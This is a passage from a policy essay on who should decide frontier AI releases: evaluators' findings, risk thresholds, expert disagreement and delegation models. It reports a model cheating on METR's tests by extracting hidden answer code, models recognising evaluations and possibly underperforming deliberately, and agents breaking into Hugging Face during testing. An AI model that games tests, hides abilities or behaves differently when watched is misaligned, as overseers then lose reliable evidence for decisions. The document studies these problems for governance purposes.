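Another American proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act, is a response to hacks by rogue models, according to Faegre Drinker's *Artificial Intelligence Briefing* (2026). A shutdown law can give a second body power over models without giving evaluators a role. If Congress let a department such as Homeland Security switch models off but assigned no evaluator to bring it cases, the department would depend on whoever happened to call. In the Fable 5 case that was Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic that also sells its own AI models.

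### A danger found two days before launch

Suppose the evaluator in the imagined case works for a licensed IVO and finishes her evaluation on Saturday. She puts the risk at 1 in 1,000, as before, and thinks attackers would need at least six months to turn the model's help into a weapon. The danger is serious, but disaster is not imminent. The developer still plans to launch on Monday.

Under FRONTIER, she must first decide whether the benefits outweigh the risk. The model would save 12 lives over the year against ten expected deaths, so if she counts only expected deaths, she has nothing to refer. If she instead gives extra weight to 10,000 people dying at once and finds the safeguards inadequate, she still can't trigger an emergency referral on the narrow reading of "imminent". If the model's new abilities have made her last report out of date, she must file a supplementary one within seven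 days, which could be five days after the launch. The developer's formal response might not reach Commerce for another three weeks.

On the broad reading, the risk is impending because the launch is on Monday. She would have to refer the case, and the Secretary could issue a provisional order on Sunday. The outcome therefore depends on one loosely defined word. Even on the broad reading, the 72-hour limit would not expire until Tuesday, so only the duty to refer "as soon as practicable" would require her to warn the Secretary before the launch.

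Under Anthropic's draft, her finding falls short of an imminent risk, so the emergency reporting duty doesn't apply, Commerce has no ground to ask a judge for a suspension, and the developer launches.

In Europe, she would have to get her evidence to the scientific panel, which could send an alert without showing that the danger was imminent. The Commission couldn't realistically demand documents, evaluate the model and restrict it by Monday. But attackers would need six months, so the Commission might still restrict the model before they could use it to cause the disaster. If the developer published the weights on Monday, though, an order in March would be useless.

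The American drafts allow fast action, but mainly against close dangers, while the European law covers more distant ones but works slowly, so a danger that is months away but becomes irreversible on launch day may not be stopped under either. The workplace safety law suggests a better test, which treats a danger as imminent if it could kill or seriously harm someone before ordinary enforcement procedures could remove it. By that test, publishing a dangerous model's weights would be an imminent danger even if the first attack were a year away, because no later procedure could get the weights back.

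A legislature could instead attach a short hold to each referral, which would let evaluators delay a deployment while the second body decides. In the earlier example, a harmless model saves 12 lives a year and a dangerous one carries a 1 in 100 chance of killing 10,000 people. Holding a harmless model for 14 days loses about half a life. Stopping a dangerous one saves 88, the 100 expected deaths minus the 12 lives it would have saved. The hold would therefore save as many lives as it loses if about one in 190 referred models were dangerous. This calculation assumes that the second body gives the right answer at the end of the 14 days, and it ignores the developer's losses. It still suggests that a brief hold can be worthwhile even when most alarms are false.

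### The missing duty to judge a model before release

All four designs rely on somebody noticing a danger, but none requires an outsider to approve each new model before release. Sexton makes this complaint about FRONTIER, but it applies to the other designs too. An IVO can meet the bill's minimum by reporting twice a year, so if a developer launched a new model the day after a report, nearly six months could pass before the next report was due.

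FRONTIER does require developers to publish a report on each new model before or at launch. The report must describe the developer's own risk assessments and how much it used outsiders, but a developer that used none would still comply. State laws don't fill this gap either. In *Toward a Federal Framework*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) sees an emerging consensus on requiring developers to implement and publish safety frameworks. Such a framework commits a developer to judging its own model by its own rules.

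Defenders can answer that a check at release would miss many dangers. Amazon's researchers reported the Fable 5 bypass only after launch, despite extensive earlier testing. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a security evaluation, with no release involved. An IVO that monitors a company continuously might catch either problem, and FRONTIER covers internal use. Commerce can also demand an extra assessment at any time, including after a substantial change to a model.

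The reply shows that continuous oversight is needed, but not that it can replace reviewing the model before launch. A legislature can require both without giving evaluators an approval power. It could require the evaluator to file a finding before release, even if only to report that she had run out of time, and let the launch go ahead unless the second body stopped it. The American AI Security Act and OpenAI's blueprint both combine a review before release with a right to launch if the reviewer is late, so a required review need not delay a launch indefinitely. The objection is therefore stronger against the present drafts than against splitting the power.

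The case for splitting the power is strongest when a developer publishes a model's weights. FRONTIER partly reflects this by listing the release of weights as an example of a substantial modification, which calls for a new risk assessment and a public report. But the developer can carry out that assessment itself and publish the report at the same time as the weights.

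## How much of a release decision technical judgement can settle

In every design that splits the power over releases, evaluators find the danger and someone else decides what to do about it. This works only if the findings are reliable enough to act on and evaluators can report a danger without also deciding, perhaps unknowingly, how much danger is acceptable.

### What a test can establish

Evaluators can be most confident in their findings when they observe a model doing something dangerous. If a model writes an exploit, an engineer can run it to see whether it works. Such findings supported OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, though someone at OpenAI still had to set the standard that the model failed to meet. People can also agree that a finding is correct but disagree about its importance, as in the dispute over whether the Fable 5 bypass gave attackers anything new.

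It is harder to measure how capable a model is overall. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it tried to estimate the model's 50% time horizon. This is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR caught the model cheating more often than any other public model it had run on the same test software. On one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The estimate depended heavily on what METR did with those attempts:

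| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual method | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | None given; beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, and METR considers none of them robust. How to score an attempt in which the model steals the answer depends partly on what the evaluator wants to know. The attempt is a failure if the question is whether the model could do a researcher's job, but it may look like a success if the concern is whether the model could break out of a restricted environment.

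METR still concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. It relied on other benchmark scores and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The inference is reasonable, but an outsider can't check it by rerunning a test, and the benchmark scores came from OpenAI, whose model was under review.

METR was somewhat reassured that the model's cheating was so easy to see, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. If future models misbehaved much less, METR might become more worried, since the models could have learned to hide it. A clean result could therefore mean that a model is safe or that it is good at evading detection. METR says that telling these apart requires deep access to a developer's internal systems, which traditional pre-release testing doesn't provide.

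Better access would help evaluators, but it also has limits. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies. The best current practice reaches only the first. The fourth would let auditors rule out significant deception by the company, but the third and fourth are not yet feasible. Even a correct conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as the company changes the model or the software around it, so the paper proposes that audit findings expire when their assumptions stop holding.

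### When a model recognises the test

A test is less informative if the model knows it is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could distinguish evaluations from real use. The researchers collected 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked each model questions such as whether the person in the conversation had a practical need or was assessing the model. Because the wording of a question affects models differently, they chose the questions that worked best for each model, up to a maximum of five.

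The 12 models had AUROC scores between 0.76 and 0.89. AUROC is the chance that a model will rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1. Among the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models, the newest in each family did best. If that pattern continues, models will get better at recognising tests as they become more dangerous.

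These scores show what models can do when someone asks them directly. They don't show that models consider, without being asked, whether they're being tested, or that models act on a suspicion that they are. The researchers also can't be sure that the models answered honestly.

Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that reasoning models' behaviour changes little when they say they are being tested. It also describes how Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. They then adjusted the model's internal activations so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users. This suggests that evaluators could sometimes correct for the problem, if the developer lets them work on the model's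 internals.

Test results can mislead in either direction when a model recognises that it is being tested. Li and colleagues point out that a model may behave well because it is being watched, or badly because it realises that nothing in a simulation has real consequences. It may also hide an ability by deliberately underperforming. But a model can't fake a working exploit, so this problem weakens proof of a dangerous ability much less than it weakens evidence about how the model tends to behave.

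*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation. That was an honest response, but somebody still had to decide whether to launch without the assessment. The evaluator could tell that evidence was missing, but technical expertise could not settle whether to delay the release until it was available.

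### How far experts disagree

Besides test results, the evaluator's figure of 1 in 1,000 rests on expert judgement, and experts disagree widely about severe AI risk.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests) spent months debating threats to humanity. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. The debate did little to narrow the gap between the two groups' estimates.

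The institute later brought 11 people who were worried about AI together with 11 sceptics for eight weeks. At the end, the worried group's median estimate of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. One of the questions that best explained their disagreement was whether an evaluator such as METR would find, before 2030, that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. But they expected the answer to close only a small part of the gap. Most of the disagreement was about how the world would respond to powerful AI over many decades, which evaluators can't determine by testing a model.

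Experts' answers also depend on the wording of the question. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Other respondents, asked about the same outcomes arising from a failure to control AI, gave a median of 10%, even though this narrower event can't be more likely than the first.

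In 2025 the institute checked the short-term forecasts from its tournament. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts had given it 8.6%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. The two groups were about equally accurate across all the questions. Forecasters' short-term accuracy had no clear relationship to how much long-term risk they expected, so the scores can't be used to judge whether the more worried or less worried forecasters are right about catastrophe.

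These forecasts concern AI as a whole, whereas an evaluator judges one model. A closer comparison is the institute's 2025 study of biological risk, which surveyed 46 experts and 22 superforecasters. The median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI models could match a team of top virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test. Most experts thought this wouldn't happen until after 2030, but a model had already done it by April 2025. With stronger safeguards on AI models and compulsory screening of synthetic DNA orders, the experts put the risk at 0.4%.

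A study like this can show officials which abilities and safeguards experts think matter. It also shows why officials shouldn't treat 1.5% as a measurement. The experts badly misjudged when the ability would arrive, and nobody has been able to check their estimate of its consequences.

An official who receives two estimates must also decide how to combine them. Suppose one evaluator says 1 in 1,000 and another says 1 in 10,000. The ordinary average is about 1 in 1,800. The geometric mean, which some forecasters prefer for combining probabilities, is about 1 in 3,200. If the limit were 1 in 2,500, the official would block the model using the ordinary average but release it using the geometric mean.

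### How an outsider can tell whom to trust

*Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), by the philosopher Alvin Goldman, suggests five kinds of evidence a layperson can use to choose between rival experts: the rivals' arguments, their interests and biases, their track records, whether other experts agree with them, and what qualified people say about their competence.

An official can judge how an evaluator responds to criticism without understanding all the science. If the developer says that her test was unrealistic, the official can see whether she answers the point or changes the subject. This method favours good debaters, though, and secrecy may prevent her from giving her best evidence.

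Agreement among evaluators is stronger evidence when they use different methods. Goldman notes that extra experts add little if they only repeat someone else's conclusion. When five evaluators all run the same benchmark, their results will share its flaws, and if the model detects that it is being tested, all five results may be misleading.

For credentials, Brundage and colleagues propose accrediting auditors and creating a body to audit them. The official would then rely on the accreditor's judgement instead of his own, but would still need some reason to trust it. Conflicts of interest are easier for him to see, especially when the developer pays the evaluator.

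A track record is the best evidence when there is one. In Goldman's example, a layperson who can't follow an astronomer's calculations can still see whether the predicted eclipse happens. Catastrophes are too rare to give the official this kind of evidence. Suppose he began with equal confidence in two evaluators, one who put the risk of disaster at 1 in 1,000 for every new model and one who put it at 1 in 10,000. He would need to see about 3,270 releases without a disaster to become 95% confident in the lower estimate. A single disaster, which would kill 10,000 people, would multiply the odds in favour of the higher estimate by ten.

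The experts have the same difficulty improving their own judgement. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein argue in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) that people develop trustworthy intuitions only where events follow regular patterns and they have enough chances to learn them. Someone who attacks a model's safeguards gets feedback within minutes and can become very skilled, but an expert who estimates the chance of an engineered epidemic may work for a whole career without finding out whether she was right.

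Evaluators could build a track record by forecasting smaller events. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) recommends collecting data on near misses and small-scale harm to improve risk estimates. Before each launch, an evaluator could also estimate the probability that outsiders will bypass the safeguards within 30 days. If she said 10% for each of 40 launches and outsiders succeeded after 16 of them, she would clearly be too optimistic. A poor record would be a reason to trust her less, though a good one wouldn't prove that she could estimate the risk of catastrophe, since the forecasting tournament found no clear link between short-term accuracy and long-term views.

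### Rudner's argument and Jeffrey's reply

Suppose evaluators did become reliable. Could they then report the facts and leave every judgement of acceptable risk to someone else?

The philosopher Richard Rudner thought that scientists could not do this. In *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), he argues as follows:

1. Scientists, as scientists, accept or reject hypotheses.
2. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely.
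3. A scientist who accepts one must therefore decide that the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong it must be depends on how bad it would be to make a mistake.
5. Judging how bad a mistake would be is a value judgement.

Rudner compares a drug that might contain a lethal amount of poison with a batch of belt buckles that might be defective. We should demand much stronger evidence before accepting that the drug is safe, because a mistake could kill someone. He also wonders how sure the scientists of the Manhattan Project needed to be that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had consciously considered the question.

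If he is right, an evaluator who writes "this model cannot help a novice make a pathogen" has already made part of the release decision. Her tests can't completely rule out that the model could help, so she must have judged the remaining doubt small enough to ignore. An evaluator more worried about epidemics might have kept testing.

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, suggests that a scientist's proper job is to assign probabilities to hypotheses, not to accept or reject them. People who have to act can then combine those probabilities with their own values.

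Jeffrey gives the example of a batch of polio vaccine that may contain live virus. How sure a scientist should be before accepting that the batch is safe depends on whether it is for children or pet monkeys, which isn't part of the hypothesis. A scientist who reports a probability doesn't need to know who will receive the vaccine. Likewise, the same finding about a model's abilities might inform a release to a few hospitals or the publication of its weights. The harm from a mistake differs so much between the two that the evaluator can't build it into her finding. On Jeffrey's view, she should report, for example, a 3% chance that the model is dangerous, rather than call it safe or unsafe.

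Rudner anticipated this reply, arguing that a scientist who reports a probability of 3% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 3%, so the same problem arises for that hypothesis. This argument isn't convincing as it stands, because being 3% confident of something is a state of mind that a person can be in without first accepting a hypothesis about its probability.

In practice, the evaluator may not have a precise probability to report. Jeffrey acknowledges that the leading statisticians of his day thought that in many cases nobody could justify any number. Severe AI risks may often be such cases. An interval as wide as METR's 13 to 11,400 hours gives an official little to calculate with, and METR was measuring a model's skill at software tasks, which should be much easier to estimate than the chance of a disaster.

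Advisers also have to put their results in a form policymakers can use. Steele's *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* revives Rudner's conclusion by extending his argument to other ways scientists communicate results. An evaluator whose confidence falls between two categories, such as "high" and "critical", still has to pick one. If "critical" would stop the launch, she has to consider which mistake would be worse.

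### Douglas on choices inside the research

Heather Douglas applies the objection to choices that scientists make before they have any result to report. In *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, she opposes the view that moral and social values have no place in the core of scientific reasoning. Her best-known example, from *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), is a study of rats exposed to dioxin, a toxic chemical. Three sets of pathologists examined slides of the same rats' livers and counted different numbers of tumours. Counting borderline slides as cancer risked overstating the danger and burdening industry, while counting them as healthy risked exposing people to a carcinogen. Any probability calculated from the counts depended on these choices.

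METR faced a similar choice when it had to classify the cheating attempts. AI evaluators also decide how long to keep trying to draw out a dangerous ability, how skilled an attacker to imagine, and what to do with a run that crashed halfway. Small leanings in these decisions can compound. Suppose an evaluator breaks a biological attack into five steps, estimates the chance that an attacker completes each one, and multiplies the results. If she raises each estimate by half to be cautious, her final figure will be 7.6 times too high (1.5 to the fifth power). That would account for most of the tenfold gap between the evaluator and the developer in the imagined case, although neither had knowingly decided how much risk was acceptable.

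In *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal* (2009), Douglas argues that scientists may use values to decide how much evidence is enough, but not as a substitute for evidence. If a mistake could kill thousands of people, an evaluator may therefore run extra tests before calling a model harmless. But she must not raise her estimate of the risk because she dislikes the company or wants AI development to slow down.

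That rule is hard to enforce from outside, because the same high estimate could come from either motive. But evaluators can show how much their choices matter. METR published all three time horizons, so readers could see how much the result depended on its treatment of cheating. The philosopher Gregor Betz (2013), in *In Defence of the Value Free Ideal*, argues that scientists can avoid value judgements by hedging their claims until nobody could reasonably doubt them. But a report can become so hedged that it no longer helps anyone decide, as when an official has only days to answer and the report places the risk somewhere between negligible and serious.

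The separation is therefore partial. An evaluator can't remove every value judgement from her estimate, but most of those that remain are about how to handle doubtful evidence. Whether hospital patients should get a treatment that puts strangers at risk is a much larger judgement, and Douglas's argument doesn't imply that an evaluator has to make it.

### The threshold for blocking a release

Jeffrey's method shows how much depends on that larger judgement. Suppose a model has probability *p* of being dangerous. Releasing it would bring a benefit *B* if it is safe and cause a net harm *H* if it is dangerous, while blocking it would bring neither.

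| | The model is safe | The model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Release | +*B* | −*H* |
| Block | 0 | 0 |

The expected value of release is (1 − *p*)*B* − *pH*. Blocking is right when this is below zero, which happens when *p* is greater than *B*/(*B* + *H*).

An official who thinks the harm would be 99 times as large as the benefit should block the model if the probability of danger exceeds 1%. One who thinks it would be nine times as large should block it only above 10%. If the evaluator estimates the probability at 3% and both officials accept that estimate, the first should block the model and the second should release it. With the benefit set at 1, the first expects a loss of 2 from the release, while the second expects a gain of 0.7.

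In the imagined case, the model saves 12 lives over the year whether or not the disaster happens. *B* is therefore 12 lives and *H* is 9,988, the 10,000 deaths minus the 12 lives saved. The threshold is 12 in 10,000, or about 1 in 833, so an official who counts only lives should release the model on the evaluator's estimate of 1 in 1,000. But he should block it if he gives deaths in a single disaster more than 1.2 times the ordinary weight. On the developer's estimate of 1 in 10,000, that weight would have to exceed 12 times the ordinary one to justify blocking the model.

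Technical judgement can settle a release decision when every credible estimate of the risk falls on the same side of every threshold that reasonable people would choose. If those thresholds run from 1% to 10%, an evaluator can settle the decision by showing that the risk is above 30%, or that it is between 0.001% and 0.1%, even though the second estimate spans a factor of 100. If she can show only that the risk is between 2% and 5%, someone still has to choose a threshold, even though her estimate spans a factor of only 2.5.

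The formula covers only release and refusal, not a delay or a restricted launch. It also allows benefits to some people to offset harm to others. Someone who thinks the strangers at risk have a right to refuse that risk would not accept this.

It also shows a gap in what evaluators know. They test for danger, so they can say a good deal about *p* and something about *H*. But they don't usually study how many patients a model would help or how soon a substitute would arrive. *B* is partly a factual matter, and doctors or economists may understand it better than someone who specialises in breaking safeguards. An evaluator who blocks a model on her own authority has to guess at *B*.

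### What developers' thresholds leave out

Developers currently choose their own thresholds and mostly define them by what a model can do. A company might, for example, promise extra safeguards once a model can substantially help a novice make a biological weapon. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, point out that such capability thresholds are used as proxies for risk but don't specify how likely or severe the harm would be. If a model crossed one, some companies would stop a release or further development, while others would strengthen security and safeguards.

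*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores one developer's framework 0% on whether it states its risk tolerance in numbers. The framework refers to abilities that "could cause severe public safety risks", but "could" might mean a 1 in 10 chance or a 1 in 10 million chance. An evaluator can say whether a model has reached a capability threshold, but an official who reads her report won't learn how much risk the company has accepted.

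There is still a good reason to use capability thresholds. Koessler and colleagues argue that evaluators can measure abilities much more reliably than risk. They recommend first deciding how much risk is acceptable, then working out which abilities would push a model past that level, and relying mainly on tests for those abilities. The value judgement then comes before the test, so the evaluator mostly answers a factual question. But this approach depends on knowing how abilities lead to harm, and Ziosi and colleagues describe that link as poorly understood, especially for rare disasters with little historical data.

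Someone must also decide whether to judge risks separately or together. Suppose the limit is 1 in 5,000 and a model carries five risks, each just below that limit. The model passes on each risk, but its total risk is close to 1 in 1,000. American rocket launch regulators used to set separate limits for debris, toxic release and blast, then replaced them with one limit for all three. Ziosi and colleagues find that AI developers tend to judge risks one by one in their frameworks and often don't explain how to add them up.

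### Who should set the threshold

In other dangerous industries, regulators, not companies, usually decide how much risk the public should bear. The US Federal Aviation Administration sets the acceptable rate of failures that would prevent safe flight and landing at no more than one per billion flight hours. British nuclear regulators consider a member of the public's yearly risk of death from a plant unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in 1 million.

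AI regulators can't simply copy these figures. Dutch nuclear rules become stricter as the possible number of deaths rises. Under the formula that Koessler and colleagues report, the probability of an accident killing 10,000 people must not exceed 1 in 100 billion a year. In the imagined case, the evaluator's estimate is 100 million times that limit, and the developer's is 10 million times that limit. If Congress adopted the Dutch standard, the model would fail under either estimate, so the dispute between them wouldn't affect the decision.

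Regulators also differ on how much risk is acceptable. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, Koessler and colleagues cite acceptable levels ranging from 1 in a million a year for British transport of dangerous substances to 1 in 100 billion a year for Swiss fixed installations and tunnels. Those levels differ by a factor of 100,000, compared with a factor of ten between the evaluator and the developer. Some of the difference may reflect the benefits of each activity and the cost of making it safer, but the levels clearly don't follow from engineering alone.

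Koessler and colleagues argue that anyone setting an AI risk threshold must decide how to weigh harms against benefits, how much to consider the cost of reducing the risk, and how cautious to be when all these estimates are uncertain. They conclude that regulators are the most legitimate body to make these decisions, because companies have a reason to be lenient. Setting the threshold in advance makes it harder to call a risk acceptable after finding it in a profitable model.

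*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) cites a survey in which 51–78% of AI experts wanted third parties, rather than developers, to set thresholds for intolerable risk. Officials and independent evaluators are both third parties, so this doesn't settle which of them should set the thresholds. A survey of experts also can't show that the public should accept the experts' view of who decides.

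Evaluators know which thresholds can be tested, and a legislature that ignored them might write a limit that nobody could apply. But their expertise does not extend to weighing patients' interests against those of possible victims. A legislature could set the broad policy and let a regulator work out the numbers after public consultation, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission did for its safety goals in the 1980s.

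Few politicians would want to defend a statute that accepted a 1 in 5,000 chance of 10,000 deaths, so they may prefer a vague word like FRONTIER's "material", which leaves whoever applies the law to decide how much risk is acceptable.

A published risk limit creates a different problem, because whoever estimates the risk effectively decides whether the model launches. If the legal limit is 1 in 5,000, a developer that privately believes the risk is 1 in 4,000 can report 1 in 6,000. An evaluator who wants to stop the model can do the reverse, and nobody could prove either of them wrong. Koessler and colleagues worry particularly about companies producing artificially low estimates. They suggest asking different assessors to estimate different steps towards a disaster, to make it harder for any one person to skew the total. Until risk estimates become more reliable, they would let thresholds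 inform a decision but not determine it. Crossing one might trigger further tests, or oblige the developer to notify a regulator with the power to veto the release.

An evaluator can also make the official's part of the decision clearer. In the imagined case, she could report her range of estimates and explain which choices affected it most. She could add that, at an estimate of 1 in 1,000, the release is worthwhile only for someone who gives deaths in a disaster no more than 1.2 times the weight of other deaths. The official would then have to say what weight he gives deaths in a disaster, and people who disagreed with him could dispute that weight instead of her tests.

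## When binding power leads to better decisions than advice

An evaluator who explains her estimates and the choices behind them gives the official what he needs, provided she is candid. But if she wants releases to be somewhat more restricted than he does, she may overstate the danger to get her way, and an official who expects this will discount what she tells him. Economists study this problem with models of two people, one who knows more and one who decides. They use the models to compare which arrangement leads to better decisions, leaving aside who has a right to decide.

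### How advice loses detail

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, modelled an expert who knows the truth and can say anything at no cost, and a decision-maker who can't check it. If the two want different things, the expert won't reveal the exact truth. At best she reveals which of several ranges it lies in, and the ranges get wider as their aims diverge. (Kono and Kandori (2021) later repaired an error in the proof, but the theorem stands.)

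The standard example can be applied to deciding how restrictive a release should be, from open sale to sale only to a few vetted hospitals. Restrictions are measured on a scale from 0, the lightest that could be right for the public, to 1, the heaviest that could be. The official wants the ideal restriction, *x*, but knows only that every value on the scale is equally likely. The evaluator has tested the model and knows *x*, but she would prefer *x* + *b*, where *b* is the gap between their aims. The official's loss is the square of the distance between the restriction he gets and the ideal, so an error of 0.2 is four times as bad as an error of 0.1.

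Suppose *b* is 0.1. If the official believed her reports, she would report 0.4 when the ideal was 0.3 and get what she wanted. He would learn to subtract 0.1, she would start adding 0.2, and he would soon learn nothing from precise reports. A coarse message can still be credible. She says "light" when the ideal is below 0.3 and "heavy" when it is above, and he responds with the middle of each range, 0.15 or 0.65. When the ideal is exactly 0.3, she wants 0.4, which is equally far from both. She prefers 0.15 when the ideal is lower and 0.65 when it is higher, so she has no reason to lie about the range.

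*Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) uses this model to test whether language models give honest advice. According to the paper, a range of length ℓ adds ℓ³/12 to the official's expected loss. With ranges of length 0.3 and 0.7, his expected loss is about 0.031. If he ignored her advice and always chose 0.5, it would be 1/12, or about 0.083.

*The Economics of Advice* (Ottaviani, 2000) shows that the number of ranges is the largest whole number *n* for which 2*n*(*n* − 1)*b* is less than 1, where *b* is the gap. A gap of 0.01 gives seven ranges, and a gap of 0.1 gives two. At 0.25 or more, only one range remains, so the expert's advice is worthless. Each range is longer than the one below it by 4*b*. Because the official knows that she leans towards restriction, he learns less from her calls for heavy restrictions than from her calls for light ones.

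### Letting the expert decide

*Authority and Communication in Organizations* (2002), by the economist Wouter Dessein, examines when a decision-maker should hand over a decision to an expert instead of asking for advice. Delegation uses everything the expert knows but shifts every decision towards her aims. In the example, the evaluator always chooses *x* + 0.1, so the official loses 0.01, about a third of his loss with the best advice.

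| Gap in aims (*b*) | Official decides alone | Best advice | Evaluator decides | Evaluator decides, up to a cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.083 | 0.016 | 0.003 | 0.002 |
| 0.10 | 0.083 | 0.031 | 0.010 | 0.009 |
| 0.27 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.073 | 0.047 |
| 0.30 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.054 |

Dessein found that delegation leads to better decisions than advice unless the gap between the expert's and the decision-maker's preferences is large compared with the decision-maker's uncertainty. Ottaviani shows that in this example delegation is better whenever advice carries any information. It is still better at a gap of 0.27, where advice is useless, and the official does better deciding alone only once the gap passes about 0.289.

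The official can't credibly promise to follow the evaluator's advice. If he could, she would tell him exactly what she wanted, and he would get the same result as under delegation. But she knows that once she has said "0.4" and he has worked out that the ideal is 0.3, he will choose 0.3. Delegation makes the promise credible because he gives up the power to override her.

He can do better still by limiting what the evaluator may choose. The best limit here is a cap of 1 − *b*, a result Ottaviani takes from earlier work by Bengt Holmström. At a gap of 0.3, full delegation is worse than deciding alone, but letting her impose any restriction up to 0.7 cuts his loss to 0.054. A legislature that thinks evaluators are too cautious could therefore let them set conditions on a release and leave outright bans to someone else. A veto is nearly the opposite of this arrangement, because it lets a cautious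 evaluator impose only the heaviest restriction.

It is less clear whether the official should keep a right to reject the evaluator's choice. Dessein found that keeping a veto usually makes the decision-maker worse off unless the conflict of interest is extreme. Marino (2007), in *Delegation versus Veto in Organizational Games of Strategic Communication*, disputes this with a model in which the threat of rejection discourages the expert from proposing poor projects. A veto can therefore do better than delegation even when the two sides' aims are close.

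Better channels for advice don't remove the advantage of binding power in this model. *Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) found that a small chance of a message going astray can improve advice, because the expert's exact words then matter less. But it also reports a finding by Maria Goltsman and colleagues that a decision-maker does better by committing to an arbitrator's ruling than by using any mediator who can only make recommendations.

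### When the only choice is yes or no

The advantage of delegation disappears if the official can only release the model or block it. Garfagnini, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2014), in *Accept or Reject?*, found that advice then leads to the same decisions as delegation whenever the advice is informative, and to better decisions when it isn't. The evaluator exaggerates when the official has a range of options, because the official can adjust the recommendation slightly. With only two options, the official must either follow the recommendation or reject it, so the evaluator loses this reason to exaggerate.

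Suppose that out of 1,000 models, 900 are safe and 100 are dangerous. Releasing a safe model brings a benefit of 1, and releasing a dangerous one does harm of 5. An evaluator passes 90% of the safe models and 20% of the dangerous ones, so she objects to 90 safe and 80 dangerous models. Releasing those 170 would bring benefits of 90 and harm of 400. Blocking them is right if more than about 17% are dangerous, and 47% are. An official who shares the public's aims will therefore block all 170 on her advice, just as she would with a veto. The public's net gain is 710, compared with 400 if he released every model.

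A far more cautious evaluator might pass only 30% of the safe models and 2% of the dangerous ones. She would object to 630 safe models and 98 dangerous ones, and releasing those would bring 630 in benefits and 490 in harm. The official would do better to overrule her and release everything, for a net benefit of 400, than to give her a veto, which would reduce it to 260. An official with the right aims can follow advice when it is worth following and ignore it otherwise, so he gains nothing by giving up the power to decide.

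A decision-maker who takes an expert's advice but keeps the final decision runs one risk. *Optimally Biased Expertise* (2022) points out that advice can settle into a pattern where the expert expects him to ignore her, so she learns nothing and recommends at random, which makes him right to ignore her. Delegation rules this out because her choice is always carried out.

The official has more reason to keep the power when he has evidence of his own, such as secret intelligence about attackers. Garfagnini and colleagues compared three arrangements for this situation. The official could take advice and decide, hand the decision to the expert whenever his own evidence was inconclusive, or require both to approve. Taking advice did best, because the expert can then say how strong her evidence is as well as which way it points, and the official can weigh it against his own.

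### When the official has the wrong aims or can't keep a commitment

Suppose the official expects to leave office before any disaster and so counts only a fifth of the harm. For the 170 models the first evaluator objected to, he now weighs benefits of 90 against harm of 80, so he overrules her every time. The public gains 400 instead of 710. Better reports wouldn't help, because he already believes everything she tells him. The same is true of a developer that would pay for only a fraction of a disaster. In either case, giving the evaluator a veto would gain the public 310.

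This argument works only if the evaluator's aims are less distorted than the official's. If the very cautious evaluator held the veto, the public would gain 260, less than it gets from an official who ignores every warning. An official who discounts disasters also has no reason to give up his power, so a legislature would have to take it from him.

Binding power can also help an official who wants only what is best for the public. Suppose a developer can build a model with cheap safeguards, which would make its release worth 1 to the public, or with costly ones, which would make it worth 5. The official announces that he will block any model with cheap safeguards. The developer expects him to back down once the model is built and hospitals are waiting for it, because approval would then give the public 1 and blocking would give it nothing. So the developer uses the cheap safeguards, and the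 official approves the model. If an evaluator had to apply a published standard and could not make exceptions, the developer would build the costly safeguards and the public would get 5.

This can work without giving the power to an evaluator. A statute could bind the official to the same standard, or his reputation might, if he deals with many developers and evaluators over the years. Alonso and Matouschek (2004), in *Relational Delegation*, model a decision-maker who faces one expert after another, and find that when the two have similar aims, the best arrangement sets a threshold for the expert's discretion, much like the cap above. But an official who will leave in two years has little reason to protect his reputation for keeping such an arrangement.

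### Formal and real authority

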